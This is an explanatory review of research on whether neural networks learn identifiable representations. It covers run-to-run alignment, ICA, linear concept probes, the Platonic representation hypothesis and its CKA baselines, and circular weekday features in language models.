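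So far it is a research programme without a central theorem. One of its questions, which matters for web corpora, is whether a larger data set helps because of its size or its diversity. A bigger crawl usually increases both. The variability condition depends only on diversity, so ten billion more pages from the same kinds of website would reduce the error from finite data without bringing the condition closer to being true.

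## What trained networks show

Theory doesn't settle which representation gradient descent finds, so the remaining evidence has to come from trained networks. Researchers can test statistical identifiability by comparing separate training runs, or structural identifiability by comparing a network's representation with known factors. Most of the evidence is about agreement between runs, which is easier to measure because it needs no labels.

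Nelson and colleagues work out how closely training runs must agree if structural identifiability holds. If every optimal run comes within δ of the true factors after an allowed transformation, any two such runs come within 2Cδ of each other, where C limits how much the transformations can stretch distances. Large disagreement between optimal runs would therefore count against structural identifiability.

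### Separate runs of the same model

Nelson and colleagues looked for the map that best carried one network's representation onto that of another, separately trained network. They tried three kinds of map. A permutation could only reorder coordinates and flip their signs, a rigid map could also rotate and uniformly rescale the representation, and a linear map could use any matrix. They measured error as the average distance between the mapped representation and its target, divided by the largest distance between any two representations.

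They also ran ICA on each network separately and matched the resulting coordinates. The last column shows how much of the gap between the permutation and the rigid map this closed. A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

| Pair of networks | Permutation | Rigid map | Linear map | ICA | Gap closed by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
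| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

A permutation aligns two runs much less well than a rotation does, so a single coordinate in one run generally has no counterpart in the other. ICA recovers part of the difference, even though it finds each network's axes without using the other network. The representations therefore seem to share some preferred axes, although these are not the networks' own coordinates. The effect is weakest in the language model, and the test doesn't show whether any of these axes match human concepts.

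The errors fit the theory less neatly than Nelson and colleagues suggest. They describe the linear alignment of the Pythia models as excellent. A linear map lowers the error by only 13% compared with a rigid one, though one might expect a much larger gain because the theorem for such models guarantees agreement only up to a linear map. For masked autoencoders, their theorem predicts that a rigid map will nearly suffice, yet a linear map lowers the error by a further 67% in one pair and 54% in the other. Some of this improvement may be overfitting, since a linear map has about twice as many free parameters as a rotation and the researchers report in-sample errors.

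It is also hard to tell whether the Pythia result of 0.131 is small without a baseline, such as the error from ignoring the first network and always guessing the second network's average representation. That error would be about 0.71 if the representations formed a round Gaussian cloud in many dimensions. It would fall to about 0.1 if a single outlier lay ten times as far from the centre as everything else, because the largest distance would be much greater.

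In a smaller but more direct test of the theory, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders to compress each image of a handwritten digit into two numbers, and varied how strongly the decoder could distort distances. Runs agreed better when the decoder distorted distances less, as the theorem predicts, even though none of the autoencoders rebuilt the digits perfectly. At one extreme the network was entirely linear. Every successful run of such a network finds the same plane, the one through the origin that fits the images most closely, but there is no reason to expect the plane's two directions to be the factors behind handwriting.

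### Word pairs in language models

Liu and colleagues tested their theorem on models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They used 27 concepts from a collection of analogies, including plural nouns, past tense, male and female words, countries and their capitals, and translations between European languages. Each concept has a list of word pairs that differ in that concept, ranging from four pairs for pronouns (such as "he" and "his") to 228 for translations between German and Spanish.

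The theorem concerns the probabilities of concepts, which nobody can observe, so they tested a consequence of it:

1. For each concept, the differences between the embeddings of paired words give a direction.
2. A linear classifier trained on the same pairs gives a weight vector.
3. If the theorem holds, each weight vector should line up with its own concept's direction and not with the other 26.

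Once all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the 27 × 27 table of dot products should therefore resemble the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. It roughly does in all the models. Liu and colleagues present this as an indirect check, because they can't collect all the latent variables behind real text.

Other explanations could also account for the results in the table. Word embeddings from the early 2010s, built from simple statistics about neighbouring words, already had consistent directions for gender and number. A classifier that separates two groups of words will also tend to point from one group towards the other, whatever produced the groups.

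Meaningless embeddings would also pass this test. For example, each word could have an independent random vector with 4,096 coordinates, and a "concept" could be 50 arbitrary word pairs. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the smallest classifier weights that fit the labels exactly would have a cosine of about 0.99 with the difference between the two groups. Their cosine with the direction of a concept made from different words would typically be about 0.02. The table would therefore look like an identity matrix even though the embeddings contained no concepts. A better test would train the classifiers on some word pairs and compute the directions from others, which random vectors would fail.

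The simulations by Liu and colleagues are more informative because the researchers generated the data from known yes-or-no latent variables. Linear classifiers recovered these latent variables more accurately when there were more observed variables, which gave more evidence about each latent one. This fits the theorem, although the simulated data is far simpler than text.

They also looked for single features of sparse autoencoders that track the classifiers' outputs. In the largest Pythia model they used (2.8 billion parameters), the best-matching features had average correlations of 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the type of autoencoder. The highest score was 0.995, for pronouns, but chance may account for much of it because that concept has only eight words and the researchers could choose among 32,768 features.

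### Comparisons with known factors

Nelson and colleagues' tests of autoencoders followed by ICA compare networks with factors chosen in advance. ICA helped on rendered images but hardly on MPI3D (photographs of a robotics set-up), and the standard errors make some of the gains uncertain. On Shapes3D (simple rendered shapes), ICA raised the modularity score from 0.36 to 0.78 in the repeated runs, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.02. On Isaac3D (a rendered kitchen), it raised the score from 0.41 to 0.64, but with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.17. The result for Falcor3D (a rendered living room) falls between these two.

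The paper reports a gain on the photographs that is probably a mistake. Its main results list a score for how easily the factors can be predicted of 0.40 before ICA and 0.66 after, but its detailed results list 0.66 for both. The detailed results are more plausible because ICA here is an invertible linear map, which can't add information. Another method, which restricts each coordinate to a small set of values, reached a modularity of 0.95 on Shapes3D and 0.61 on the photographs. Building the right restriction into the network can therefore work better than looking for axes afterwards.

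The same researchers applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists had switched off a gene in some of the cells, and the task was to tell these cells from untreated ones. Images also differ for technical reasons between plates, the trays that hold the cells, so the researchers tested classifiers on plates left out of training. The scores below give the probability that a classifier ranks a treated sample above an untreated one, so guessing would score 0.5. All the rotations come after whitening, which gives every direction the same variance.

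| Gene | Original representation | Whitened | Whitened and randomly rotated | Whitened with ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

The random rotation is a useful control because the classifiers were decision trees. These split the data on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when a coordinate carries information about a single cause. ICA beat the random rotation for all six genes the researchers tested, by 0.023 to 0.043, which is good evidence that ICA's axes are better than arbitrary ones. But the researchers did not check whether any one coordinate matched a gene or a plate, so better classification is only indirect evidence that the method separated biological from technical factors.

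*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) tested, in widely used vision models, whether predictions of an image's hue, saturation or brightness change when one of the other two shifts. DINO, which learns from several views of each image without labels, separated these factors well. SimCLR, a contrastive method, had mixed results. A supervised vision transformer and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of missing image regions, did poorly. All of these networks learned from photographs, so training on photographs doesn't by itself determine whether a network separates the factors.

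DINO's good result doesn't follow from the theorem on content and style either. DINO trains with colour distortion, which makes hue part of the style, and the theorem covers only content. The result also depends on which factors are tested, since a network that failed this test might still separate red, green and blue.

Separating factors also appears to be useful. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) discusses a 2024 study of CLIP models by Abbasi and colleagues. In that study, models that separated attributes from objects more cleanly were also better at recognising unusual combinations of the two. But this is a correlation across models, and it doesn't show how close even the best of them came to fully recovering the factors.

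### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Most comparisons between large models measure agreement. The dominant interpretation comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), when the project began in early 2023, most research on similar representations had concerned only computer vision. The new claim was that vision models and language models also become more similar to each other as they grow.

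The hypothesis resembles the identifiability argument. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a generating process in which one latent space produces all observations, with a separate mixing function for each kind of data, such as images or text. It notes that many methods for comparing representations implicitly assume that learning inverts this process. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that identifiability theory may explain the convergence, and that networks with different training objectives may end up alike because many of those objectives are versions of cross-entropy.

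Researchers compare a vision model with a language model by giving them matching images and captions. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the ten images closest to a given image in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counts how many of those images and captions match. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), computes a table of similarities between all pairs of items for each model and measures how nearly proportional the two tables are. CKA therefore depends on the arrangement of the whole collection, not just on close neighbours.

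Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size can inflate such scores for two reasons:

- **Width.** With many dimensions and few samples, even unrelated representations get a high CKA. For two tables of independent random numbers with d columns and n rows, it is roughly d/(n + d). With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 samples, this is 0.8.
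- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 chances to find a high score, and deeper models give more.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. With ten neighbours and 1,024 samples, unrelated representations share about 1% of them, whatever their width.

Their correction repeatedly shuffles the captions so they no longer match the images, and reruns the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. The score that only 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed becomes zero, while a perfect match still counts as 1. If that threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

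Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The distances to those neighbours did not match across models, however. The researchers conclude that capable models converge on which items are close to one another, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic version, since matching the whole geometry would also match the neighbours.

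Researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast need not be between local and global agreement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the criteria for agreement in a single mathematical structure and find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria hold reliably across separate runs. Reizinger and colleagues add that self-supervised representations are often but not always similar, and that dimensional collapse limits the hypothesis to some models.

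None of these scores directly tests the theorem by Roeder and colleagues. The theorem allows two networks to differ by any invertible linear map, which can change both distances and neighbours, so a low CKA doesn't contradict it. High neighbour overlap doesn't confirm it either. Two of the image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained, which arranged their classes differently, could give each photograph fairly similar neighbours even if no linear map related their representations.

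Neighbour overlap can't identify the true factors either. Rotating the position and lighting axes by 45 degrees mixes the two factors but leaves all distances unchanged, so the rotated representation has exactly the same neighbours as one of the true factors.

### Days of the week on a circle

Linear probes test for a concept along a single direction, but some concepts need more than one direction to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in calendar order around one circle and the months around another. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

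To find such features, they grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and inspected what each group represented. They then asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31. When they moved the internal representation of the starting day to another point on the circle, the answer changed to match. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire layer. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only eight questions correctly, so a network can contain such a structure without using it well.

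These features are nonlinear only in a limited sense. The circle lies in a plane, and a linear probe can read off its two coordinates. But neither coordinate is the day by itself, and the two aren't independent, because their squares sum to a constant. A method that looks for independent factors therefore has no good axes to choose. For seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the average fourth power of a coordinate is 3/8 in every direction, so a version of ICA based on fourth powers can't distinguish between directions.

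It is less clear whether the circle represents continuous time. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a day's representation slightly towards the previous day and "very late" moved it slightly towards the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated this test, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, while a change of the same size outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

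Sentences expressing doubt about the day didn't produce representations in the gaps between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation stayed close to the line from the centre of the circle through one of the days, and moved towards the centre as the uncertainty increased. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

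That suits a theory with discrete concepts better than one with smooth factors, but a list of seven unordered values doesn't explain the circle. The statistics of text might explain it. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Karkada and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues that traces such shapes to regularities in the training data. Suppose, for example, that the similarity between the contexts of two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are. Each row in the 7 × 7 table of similarities is then the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in such a table are always sines and cosines, and if neighbouring days are the most similar, the strongest pair places the days on a circle in calendar order. Any method that compresses these statistics would find the circle without inverting a process that generates text.

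### When agreement has other causes

The calendar is real, so in this case common statistics lead different models to something true, but they can also lead different models to the same mistake. Agreement is evidence that networks have learned the true factors only to the extent that networks with the wrong factors would be less likely to agree. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that networks recover the true factors, and is certain that they would then agree. If networks with the wrong factors would also agree 90% of the time, observing agreement raises that probability only to about 53%.

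A shared architecture can give networks similar representations before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The width of the models may inflate both numbers, but that would not easily explain why training lowers the score. A random network still maps similar inputs to similar outputs, so two of them can represent the same sentences as similar. Across models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the paper also finds the strongest convergence on difficult problems, where the models' reasoning fails.

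A shared objective and starting point can do the same. In the earlier example with barking and fur, a hundred runs that start from zero would all reach the same wrong answer.

Shared data is harder to rule out as an explanation for agreement between vision models and language models. This agreement looks like the best evidence for the Platonic hypothesis because one kind of model learned from pixels and the other from words. Three of the five families of vision models that Gröger and colleagues tested, however, learned from human language as well as from images. The ImageNet-21K classifiers had category names as labels, and both CLIP families learned from captions. The other two, DINOv2 and masked autoencoders, had no labels, so their agreement with language models is more informative. But people still chose what to photograph and what to write about, so anything they rarely notice would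 be missing from both kinds of data. Two models can also group churches with churches without agreeing on the finer factors behind each picture.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem from philosophy. Suppose a network has an internal state that occurs for horses and also for cows seen on a dark night. The state could represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it could correctly represent "horse or cow in the dark". Finding the same state in a second network would not help decide which. The paper argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, perhaps one based on how models use the representation in tasks.

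In the weekday experiments by Engels and colleagues, changing the representation changed the answer, which shows that the models use the circle to calculate with days. This is a step toward showing that a network has recovered the factors behind its data. Researchers would also have to change those factors independently in the world and check that the right parts of the representation change with them, as the light tunnel and the gene experiments make possible.
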